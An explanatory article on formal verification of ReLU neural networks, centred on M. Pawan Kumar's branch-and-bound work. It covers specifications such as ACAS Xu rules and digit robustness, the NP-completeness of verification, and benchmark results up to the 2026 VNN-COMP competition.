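# What M. Pawan Kumar's formal verification of neural networks can and cannot guarantee for safety

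## Kumar's research and the kind of statement it proves

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, or finding an input in that set that violates the property. Engineers have long applied such proofs to computer chips and critical software. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their behaviour down. Training sets thousands or millions of numerical weights from examples, and a person cannot tell from reading them what the network will do on a new input. A verification algorithm treats the trained network as a mathematical object and tries to answer one precise question about it.

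M. Pawan Kumar helped develop such algorithms. According to the biography printed with his *Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), the abstract of a summer-school talk, he held faculty posts at Ecole Centrale Paris from 2012 to 2015 and at the University of Oxford from 2015 to 2021, then became a research scientist at DeepMind. At Oxford he led the OVAL group, whose research includes global optimisation for neural network verification, according to the university's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)*. In May 2025 he was at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *AlphaEvolve* with Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), a white paper on a coding agent for scientific discovery. He wrote his verification papers with others, so his own descriptions of the field are mainly in the abstracts of his talks.

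Kumar prepared a tutorial for the VMCAI Winter School (2019), a school on formal methods held in Lisbon that January. In its abstract, *Neural Network Verification*, he named autonomous navigation and personalised medicine as safety-critical applications in which neural networks were to replace a human. He called formal verification "a key step" in deployment because a wrong decision in these applications carries a high risk. He made nearly the same argument in his abstract for an Oxford mathematics seminar on 1 March (University of Oxford, *Seminar series*, 2019), with autonomous cars in place of navigation, and said he would describe the mathematical obstacles that limit the size of solvable problems. By July 2023, at the Safe and Trusted AI summer school, he was motivating the subject with robustness certification and applications in science, and named no particular safety-critical use.

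The 2023 abstract does not mention cars or clinics, but this is no evidence that Kumar had changed his mind about them, since an abstract announces a talk and does not record it. The abstract defines verification as proving or disproving that "a given neural network satisfies a given specification". Somebody has to supply that specification, and the algorithm does not check whether it is the right one.

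### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output a score for each possible label. The network computes the output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the units did nothing more, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear function, however many layers it had. Many networks therefore apply the function max(x, 0), called ReLU, at each hidden unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

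For any particular input, each hidden unit is either passing or blocked. Once it is fixed which units pass and which are blocked, the network is linear. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions, with one linear function on each, and the network is called piecewise linear. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020), with Kumar as last author, covers only such networks. Fully connected and convolutional layers qualify, as does max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not. The paper describes piecewise-linear networks as the majority in practice. That description fits image classifiers of that period better than it fits today's language models, whose attention layers use exponentials.

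Their running example is small enough to solve by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −2 and 2. The hidden units compute a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. At least one hidden unit is always zero and the other equals |x₁ + x₂|, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, y is never below −4 and the property holds.

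### The formal problem

In general there is a network that computes a function f, a bounded set C of inputs and a property P of outputs. The statement to prove is:

*for every x in C, the output f(x) satisfies P.*

The specification consists of the set C and the property P. Bunel and colleagues let P be any Boolean formula over linear inequalities, which means any conditions of the form "this weighted sum of the outputs exceeds this threshold", combined with AND, OR and NOT.

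Every such property can be checked by asking whether the minimum of a single number over C is positive. For one inequality, c·f(x) > b, the network gets an extra last layer that computes c·f(x) − b. If the minimum of this output over C is positive, the inequality holds everywhere in C. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. For several inequalities joined by OR, at least one of the differences has to be positive, so the largest must be. For AND, the smallest has to be positive, and the smallest of some numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. NOT reverses an inequality. A network that can compute maxima can therefore encode the whole formula, and ReLU units can compute maxima because max(u, v) = u + max(v − u, 0). The enlarged network is still piecewise linear and has a single output.

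In the small example, the added layer computes y + 5. Its minimum is 1, so the property holds with a margin of 1. If the property were y > −3, the added layer would compute y + 3 and its minimum would be −1. The input (2, 2), where y is −4, would then be a counterexample. The sign of the minimum is enough to decide whether the property holds, though the size of the margin is also useful.

According to Bunel and colleagues, the conversion lets one procedure handle a property with several ORs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an earlier verifier that had to break such a property into separate queries. The conversion does not make a problem easier to solve.

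### Two specifications

A classifier of handwritten digits reads the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image, returns ten scores, and predicts the digit with the highest score. For a chosen image of a 7 and a distance ε, let C be the L∞ ball of images in which every pixel is within ε of the same pixel in the chosen image. Let P be the condition that the score for 7 is higher than each of the other nine scores, which is nine inequalities joined by AND. The verifier finds the smallest lead that 7 has over any other digit across all images in C. If that lead is positive, the network is locally robust at the chosen image, meaning that it predicts 7 for every image in C.

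On their larger digit network, Bunel and colleagues chose values of ε from 0.14 to 0.175. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, as it usually does with these images, an ε of 0.15 lets every pixel change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to 15 per cent of the full range. Each pairing of an image with an ε is a separate property, so a proof about one 7 covers other 7s only if they lie in its ball. The definition protects the training image's label, but the experiments protect the label the network predicts. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1, the property in the experiments can still hold, and the proof then establishes that the network classifies every image in the ball as a 1.

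The other specification comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first built around a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. The table's size raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware could store it, so researchers compressed it into 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers as input and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks it uses.

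Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks. Under the third, a network must not answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and coming closer. As a specification, the situation looks like this:

| Reading | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction in which the intruder lies, from own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side) |
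| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (π, or about 3.14, is exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting in the horizontal plane. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At least one of the other four scores must therefore be lower, which is expressed as four inequalities, this time joined by OR. Katz and colleagues tested the rule on 42 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last another minute or more. Their verifier proved the rule on all 42 in a little under eight hours of computing.

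The proof covers only the ranges in the table, which are narrower than what the English sentence describes. An intruder at 1,400 feet is outside them. So is one whose heading is −3.12 radians, even though that is also almost head-on, because headings are measured from −π to π and the rule includes only the positive end.

The box in the table differs from the digit example in where its bounds come from. Its authors described a situation in the air and ruled out an advisory that would be wrong in it, without centring the box on a recorded example. The shapes are equivalent, because stretching the axes turns the box into an L∞ ball too. C can consist of more than one box. The sixth rule covers a distant intruder whose direction is either above 0.7 radians or below −0.7, which gives two separate boxes. Katz and colleagues also wrote a robustness property with no reference point. They placed two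 copies of a network side by side and checked whether any two inputs within a small distance of each other give similar scores, but they could prove this only for small networks.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) quotes Edsger W. Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", as does the extended paper of 2020. A test runs the network on a finite number of inputs. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered even that insufficient because a fault could lie between the sampled points. Testing every possible image is infeasible for the digit classifier. Even if each pixel could take only the two extreme values in its range, the ball would contain about 10²³⁶ images.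 A proof has to cover every image in the ball, and Bunel and colleagues stress that it must show that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one.

A verifier can prove a property, find a counterexample, or run out of time before doing either. All three happened when Katz and colleagues checked the aircraft rules. The first rule requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. They reached no answer on the seventh rule, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. After a timeout, the network may satisfy or violate the property, so a timeout is not even weak evidence that the property holds.

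Counterexamples also need interpretation. For the eighth rule, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already pointed to the same discrepancy, and the authors intended to remove it by retraining. The second rule, that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scored advisory for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The authors judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The rule had not allowed for this bias and needed correcting.

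A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Bunel and colleagues did this in their experiments and gave a solver no credit if the input it returned did not violate the property, even when the property was false. A general-purpose optimisation solver that they included as a baseline returned several incorrect counterexamples.

Nobody can check a claim of proof by running the network once, so we have to rely on the method that produced it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, settles every property it accepts. An incomplete verifier is sound but proves only some of the true properties. In the small network from earlier, x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a lies between 0 and 4, and b has the same range. A verifier that bounds each unit separately can prove only that y is at least −8. This bound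 is correct but too loose to establish y > −5, because it allows for a and b both being 4, which no input can produce. More computing time will not help this verifier unless it also splits the problem into parts.

Searches for adversarial inputs have the opposite limitation, since they can refute a false property but never prove a true one, and Bunel and colleagues class them as unsound. The complete verifiers from Kumar's group combine these searches with incomplete verifiers. According to OVAL's description of its published code, the incomplete verifier gives lower bounds on the minimum, the search gives upper bounds, and branch and bound tightens both by dividing the problem. In the 2019 tutorial, Kumar also described using approximate methods during training, which in practice has produced networks that an exact algorithm can verify efficiently.

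Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their algorithm are sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact numbers. Their program rounds, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 of the main algebraic steps and restored the equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. Most experiments required two restorations or fewer. They state that this procedure increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, so the proofs for the 42 aircraft networks depend on the remaining rounding errors not having changed the results.

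## Why a complete proof can take exponential time

A complete verifier must prove or disprove every property it takes as input. For ReLU networks, verifiers do this by dividing the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with each additional hidden unit.

### Three ways to bound the small network

In the earlier two-unit network, the task is to prove y > −5. Let s = x₁ + x₂, so that a = max(s, 0) and b = max(−s, 0). Interval arithmetic, which bounds each unit separately, gives only y ≥ −8, as before.

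Checking every combination of passing and blocked units gives a tighter bound. There are four:

| Unit a | Unit b | Where this happens | Output y | Lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passing | blocked | s ≥ 0 | −s | −4 |
| blocked | passing | s ≤ 0 | s | −4 |
| blocked | blocked | s = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| passing | passing | s = 0 | −s + s = 0 | 0 |

The network is linear in each row, so finding the lowest y in that row means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is called a linear program, and computers can solve it quickly. The lowest value in the table is −4, which proves the property.

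A relaxation gives the same answer without separating the cases. Between s = −4 and s = 4, the graph of max(s, 0) is flat at zero and then rises to 4. It never goes above the straight line joining its two ends, which has height (s + 4)/2. Hence a ≤ (s + 4)/2, and by the same argument b ≤ (−s + 4)/2. Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4.

The general rule, for a unit whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, is

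*output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).*

The sloping line, together with output ≥ 0 and output ≥ z, encloses the graph in a triangle. Bunel and colleagues derive the line from a switch δ, which is 1 if the unit is passing and 0 if it is blocked. The switch imposes two limits, output ≤ uδ and output ≤ z − l(1 − δ). If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the two limits are equal at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the sloping line. The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum is 2 when z ranges from −4 to 4, and 1 when z ranges from −2 to 2, so narrower ranges give tighter bounds.

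The journal paper gives the refined bounds on y in this example as −3 and 5. This contradicts its equations, in which the input (2, 2) gives y = −4 and no input gives a positive y. The correct bounds are −4 and 0. The relaxation still proves y > −5 without any splitting, as the paper concludes.

In larger networks, the relaxation is often too loose to prove the property. Loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges for the next. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) also points out that any method that relaxes each ReLU separately has limited precision. If the bound falls below the threshold, this does not show whether a counterexample exists or the relaxation is too loose, so the verifier has to split the problem.

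### Branch and bound

Branch and bound organises the splitting. The verifier works on the enlarged network, whose single output must stay positive. It keeps a list of unsettled parts, which at the start contains only the whole problem, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a part from the list. Bunel and colleagues choose the one with the smallest lower bound.
2. Split it into smaller parts that together cover it.
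3. Bound the minimum on each new part. A relaxation supplies a lower bound. Running the network on any input in the part supplies an upper bound, because the minimum cannot exceed a value that the network actually produces.
4. Discard every new part whose lower bound is positive, since it cannot contain a counterexample, and return the others to the list.

If an input tried in the third step gives an output of zero or less, it is a counterexample and the search stops. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. The same loop can also compute the minimum if it discards parts whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound so far, and stops when the two overall bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

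In the small network, splitting on a single unit makes a large difference. Suppose the verifier uses only interval arithmetic, which gives y ≥ −8 for the whole problem, and splits on unit a. If a is passing, s lies between 0 and 4, so b is zero and y ≥ −4. If a is blocked, a is zero and b is at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. Both bounds are above the threshold of −5, so the proof is finished. The verifier doesn't need to split on b, because fixing the state of a also fixes the state of b.

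Suppose the verifier instead splits the input range by halving the range of x₁. With x₁ between −2 and 0, s lies between −4 and 2, so a is at most 2, b is at most 4 and y ≥ −6. The other half gives the same bound. Both bounds are below −5, so the verifier halves the range of x₂ in each half. Each of the four resulting squares gives y ≥ −4. This proof had to bound six parts, the two halves and the four squares, while the split on a needed two.

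### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

When Kumar and his co-authors began this work, two of the leading complete verifiers were Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, and Planet, which Ruediger Ehlers published in 2017. Both came from satisfiability modulo theories, a branch of automated logic that combines true-or-false reasoning with arithmetic. Bunel and colleagues showed in the first version of their paper that both perform branch and bound, although neither was presented as a search for a minimum.

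Reluplex gives every quantity in the network a tentative value and repairs inconsistencies one at a time. On the small network, where it looks for an input with y ≤ −5, it reaches x₁ = x₂ = −2, a = 1, b = 4 and y = −5 after three repairs. All the linear equations now hold, but a should be 0. Setting a to 0 will break another equation, and the repairs may continue indefinitely. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU into its passing and blocked cases after repairing it a set number of times, which was five in the experiments of Katz and colleagues.

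In branch-and-bound terms, the repairs are a search for an upper bound of zero or less. The lower bound comes from a relaxation that requires each undecided unit's output to be at least 0, at least its input and at most u. If these looser constraints have no solution, Reluplex discards the part. The relaxation omits the triangle's sloping upper line, so in the small network it allows a = b = 4 at s = 0 and gives a lower bound of −8, no better than interval arithmetic.

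Planet does use the triangle, and settles the small network before its search begins. On harder problems, it sets units to passing or blocked one at a time and checks after each choice whether the relaxation still allows a counterexample. It has no rule for choosing which unit to set next, and it can report a counterexample only after setting every unit. Both verifiers also use conflict analysis, which records contradictory combinations of settings so the search can avoid them.

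The common description let Bunel and colleagues change one part of a method at a time. Planet, for example, builds its relaxation once for the whole problem. They kept Planet's triangle relaxation and type of split but recomputed the range of every unit after each split, which shrinks the triangles.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Both earlier verifiers split ReLUs, and Bunel and colleagues pointed out that they could have split the input range instead. An input split is simple because it changes only the limits on one input. The verifier can then tighten the ranges in every layer, and each new part is a box that always contains inputs. A ReLU split may leave the ranges in earlier layers unchanged and may create a part that no input can reach.

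Input splitting can produce exponentially many boxes as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of an aircraft network's five inputs once gives 32 boxes, and doing the same for the 784 pixels of a digit image gives about 10²³⁶. A verifier need not split every pixel, but a single pixel usually has little influence on the output, so halving its range may barely improve the bound. ReLU splits act directly on the units that make the relaxation loose.

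Splitting on ReLU units eventually ends, because once every unit is fixed as either passing or blocked, the remaining problem is a linear program that can be solved exactly. Dividing the input into smaller boxes isn't guaranteed to reach such a point, since a box can straddle the boundary between two linear regions however small it becomes.

### The worst case and NP-completeness

A ReLU is undecided if its input can be negative or positive within the part under examination. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of passing and blocked units. If all 300 units of an aircraft network are undecided, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. A computer that settled a billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to settle that many.

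A problem with many patterns is not necessarily hard, because a cleverer method might avoid examining them. *Reluplex* provides the main evidence that no method can always do so. It proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. If the output conditions describe a violation, such an input is a counterexample.

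NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

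Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x computes "not". For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

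*1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),*

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up the clauses. If there are m of them, the output can reach m only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches m would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

The original 2017 proof had gaps. Inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs extra units to force them to 0 or 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the 2017 units also accept every value in between. If every input is one half, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, so the network outputs m even for a formula with no solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced these units with ones that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

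The other gap was that Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that a sufficiently short one exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of passing and blocked units, which turns the check into a linear program. In the extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they deduced that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one that can be written with only polynomially many digits. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

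Finding a counterexample is therefore a different task from proving that none exists. A counterexample may be hard to find, but it is short and easy to check, and a lucky search can find one early. When the property is true, branch and bound has to rule out a counterexample in every part, and its proof is the full list of those parts, which can be exponentially long. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would work for every true property. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a property is true is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for problems in which a "no" answer has a short certificate, even if the network has one hidden layer and the property is only that its single output never exceeds a threshold.

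All of this depends on P ≠ NP, because both tasks would have polynomial-time algorithms if P equalled NP. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so algorithms slower than polynomial but faster than exponential could still exist. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies P ≠ NP, states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) still treated the hypothesis as an assumption in its September 2026 revision.

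### How far the worst case reaches

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. It does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, and the count of 2ⁿ patterns can be far too pessimistic. Consider one layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs. Each unit switches between blocked and passing along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most

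*C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936*

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of 50. The number of conceivable patterns is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so nearly all of them belong to no region.

For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues apply this count layer by layer, since the boundaries of each new layer can cut every existing region again. An aircraft network with six layers of 50 units has at most 2,369,936⁶ regions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. That is far too many to list, though it is about 10⁵² times smaller than 2³⁰⁰. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the time to check every region grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs, and Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do essentially better in general if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The count does not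 help with images, because with 784 inputs, 50 boundaries can produce all 2⁵⁰ regions.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. The proof builds networks from logical formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their m clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Each network's maximum output therefore lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight changes the answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). Under the same assumption, no complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise added. Soltanalian states that the theorem does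 not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

The aircraft networks were much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues needed 52,080 splits to prove the rule about an intruder straight ahead on all 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 22, though each network had 300 ReLUs. They often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others, just as fixing a had settled b in the small network.

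Better relaxations can reduce the number of splits further. Ferrari and colleagues constrain several ReLUs jointly, which excludes combinations of outputs that a separate triangle relaxation for each ReLU would allow. They also observe that each split achieves less on larger networks, and on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify, because so many units remain undecided. If P ≠ NP, no improvement of this kind can remove the worst case, because a method that chose splits and computed bounds in polynomial time, and kept the number of parts polynomial for every network, would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

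## How large a network can be verified

Researchers measure how large a network a verifier can handle in practice, because the exponential worst case does not determine this. They give several verifiers the same properties and time limit, and count how many properties each one proves or disproves.

### Aircraft and digit networks

Bunel and colleagues ran the verifiers of their day on 188 properties of the aircraft networks, with one processor core and up to two hours per property. Reluplex, the best of the earlier methods, settled 149 properties (79.26 per cent). Their own best method, BaBSB, settled 185 (98.40 per cent) within one hour each, and it matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. BaBSB repeatedly splits the input range, each time on the input it estimates will improve the bound most. It took 1.81 seconds on each part of the problem, against 0.30 seconds for Reluplex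 and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer parts. Some of its lead over Reluplex may come from software, because the two used different linear-program solvers and BaBSB's was potentially faster.

The digit classifiers were a harder test. Both are convolutional networks that read 784 pixels. The larger has 4,804 hidden units and came from earlier work on robust training. The smaller is a reduced version built for the study, with 1,226 hidden units. There were 1,200 properties to verify on the small network, with ε from 0.11 to 0.14, and 1,000 on the large one, with ε from 0.14 to 0.175. The time limit was one hour.

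The authors ruled out most methods before the main test by trying them on easy properties, which a general-purpose optimisation solver using Planet's relaxation could settle within 100 seconds. The verifiers Planet, Reluplex and Neurify timed out on every property. So did one of the authors' own methods, which recomputed the tightest available bounds after every ReLU split. BaBSB settled only a few because it splits inputs, which works badly when there are 784 of them.

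BaBSR, the method that did best overall, splits ReLUs and accepts looser bounds to save time. It scores every undecided unit in a single backward pass and splits the one with the highest score. On the hardest properties of the small network, the general-purpose solver still did slightly better.

Each linear program took 0.17 seconds on the small network. For the large one, the paper gives "more than 2 seconds" in one place and "more than 5 seconds" in another. An hour allows about 21,000 linear programs on the small network and fewer than 1,800 on the large one, or fewer than 720 if the higher figure is right. The authors concluded that solving linear programs was the main bottleneck for larger networks. A year later, Lu (2021) wrote in *Towards Robust Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that Kumar supervised, that verification could still handle only networks "much smaller than those used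 in real-life applications".

### What made a property hard

The authors also changed one feature of a network at a time, starting with 10 inputs, four layers of 25 hidden units and a property that held by a margin of 1,000. Verification took longer with more inputs and with wider layers. Properties that were true or false by a large margin were easy, and those with a small margin were much harder. One would expect this from branch and bound, since even a loose lower bound can prove a property that holds by a wide margin. Almost all the methods followed the same trends, which suggests that the difficulty came from the problems rather than from a particular algorithm. But this test used only 27 networks, and the authors advise care in generalising from it.

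On the same digit network, a larger input set (a larger ε) also makes the property harder to verify. On a separate set of artificial networks, whose units were strongly correlated within each layer, the general-purpose solver beat every other method and BaBSR was among the worst. BaBSR scores units as if fixing one leaves its neighbours unchanged, which is false when they are correlated.

### Faster bounds and better splits

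Kumar and his co-authors then worked on reducing the computation that the linear programs require. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) kept the triangle relaxation but replaced the general-purpose solver. The method gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values passed between them, and adds the differences between the copies, weighted by multipliers ρ, to the objective. With the multipliers fixed, each layer becomes a small problem that a computer can solve directly. The minimum values of these problems add up to a valid lower bound for any choice of multipliers, and the method adjusts the multipliers to raise that bound.

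The small network from earlier shows how this works. Units a and b receive s and −s, where s lies between −4 and 4. If both have the same price ρ, each unit contributes at least −2 − 4|ρ − ½| to the bound. The input layer contributes nothing, because s and −s cancel. The result is

*y ≥ −4 − 8|ρ − ½|.*

At ρ = 0 the copies can differ freely, so both units can receive 4 at once, and the bound is −8, the same as with interval arithmetic. At ρ = ½ the bound is −4, the exact minimum. A verifier that stopped early, at ρ = 0.4, would have a bound of −4.8, which is enough to prove y > −5. A standard linear-programming solver that stops early may not produce a usable bound.

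The calculations resemble the forward and backward passes of a neural network, so they suit graphics processors (GPUs). One GPU could solve several hundred linear programs at once.

Fewer splits also save time. Strong branching, an effective but slow rule, computes the bounds that many possible splits would give and keeps the best. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to imitate its choices. On several convolutional networks, the second network roughly halved both the number of branches and the time, compared with the best hand-designed rule. A model trained on small networks also worked on larger ones. The proof stays valid even if the second network chooses badly, because a poor split only wastes time.

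*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) combines the fast bounds with a new splitting rule in a system called Branch and Dual Network Bound. The rule uses a quickly computed score to find promising splits and a fast bound to choose among them. It performed about as well as learned branching without the long training. According to the abstract, the system cut average verification times by factors of up to 50 on robustness properties. If every additional undecided ReLU doubled the work, a 50-fold speedup would allow only five or six more of them in the same time. The work usually grows more slowly than that on real problems, so the same speedup allows more.

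Other groups have continued both lines of work. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reuses results from finished parts of the search. If the verifier has proved the property for the case in which units p and q are both blocked, no counterexample can have both blocked. The verifier therefore adds δₚ + δ_q ≥ 1 to the rest of the problem, where each δ is the unit's switch. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) simulates candidate splits before choosing one, and reports substantial speed-ups in two complete verifiers.

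### Training networks to be easier to verify

The other response is to change the network. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained networks against attacks from a larger input set than the one they later verified. They also penalised the gap between the exact verification problem and its relaxation, estimating this gap with interval arithmetic. A ReLU that always passes or always blocks its input adds nothing to the gap, so the penalty favours networks with fewer undecided units. At the time, the method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and proved robustness for small perturbations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

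*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which Kumar also co-wrote, makes the trade-off adjustable. An attack overestimates how safely the correct label leads, because it may miss the worst input. Interval arithmetic underestimates the lead. One of the paper's methods trains the network on a mixture of the two:

*(1 − α) × lead under attack + α × guaranteed lead.*

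Setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting α = 1 trains the network only on the guaranteed bound. MTL-IBP, a related method from the same paper, mixes the two training losses instead of the two leads.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. "Proved" in the table is the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball.

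| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

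Training a network to be provable lowers its accuracy a lot. Classifiers trained only for accuracy have long scored above 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. The standard network here scores 83.54 per cent when trained to be provable against changes of 2/255, less than one per cent of the brightness range, and 57.19 per cent when trained for changes of 8/255.

The wide network at 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer properties for it and timed out more than twice as often. If every timeout had instead ended in a proof, the proved share would be 74.61 per cent for the wide network and 72.62 per cent for the standard one, so these figures do not show which network is more robust.

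### The 2026 competition

Research groups have compared their verifiers at an annual competition since 2020. The 2026 competition had thirteen entries. Its main track had 24 sets of problems, containing 3,373 instances in total, and each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

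The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, or 93.8 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It computes bounds by passing linear functions backward through the network on a GPU, which avoids most of the linear programs that had slowed BaBSR. It tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of these functions, then uses branch and bound if they are still too loose. Its developers cite the first version of the branch-and-bound paper by Kumar and his co-authors for this last step. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also uses branch and bound and settled 3,108 instances. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

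Verification of the aircraft networks has improved since 2020. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Algorithms account for only part of the improvement, because the hardware was also better than the single core used in 2020.

The overall rate of 93.8 per cent is a poor guide to how verification would go on a new network. Nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled all of these. Without them, its rate is 90.9 per cent. The teams that proposed the problems also selected them, sometimes removing the easiest cases and sometimes those with known counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property without any splitting, settled 1,551 instances, or 46 per cent. The 60 instances made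 from the six networks in the table above were much harder, and the winner settled 38 of them. Many of these instances were chosen because they had been slow to verify.

### Parameter count and difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. On two much smaller vision transformers, the winner settled only 61.5 per cent of the properties.

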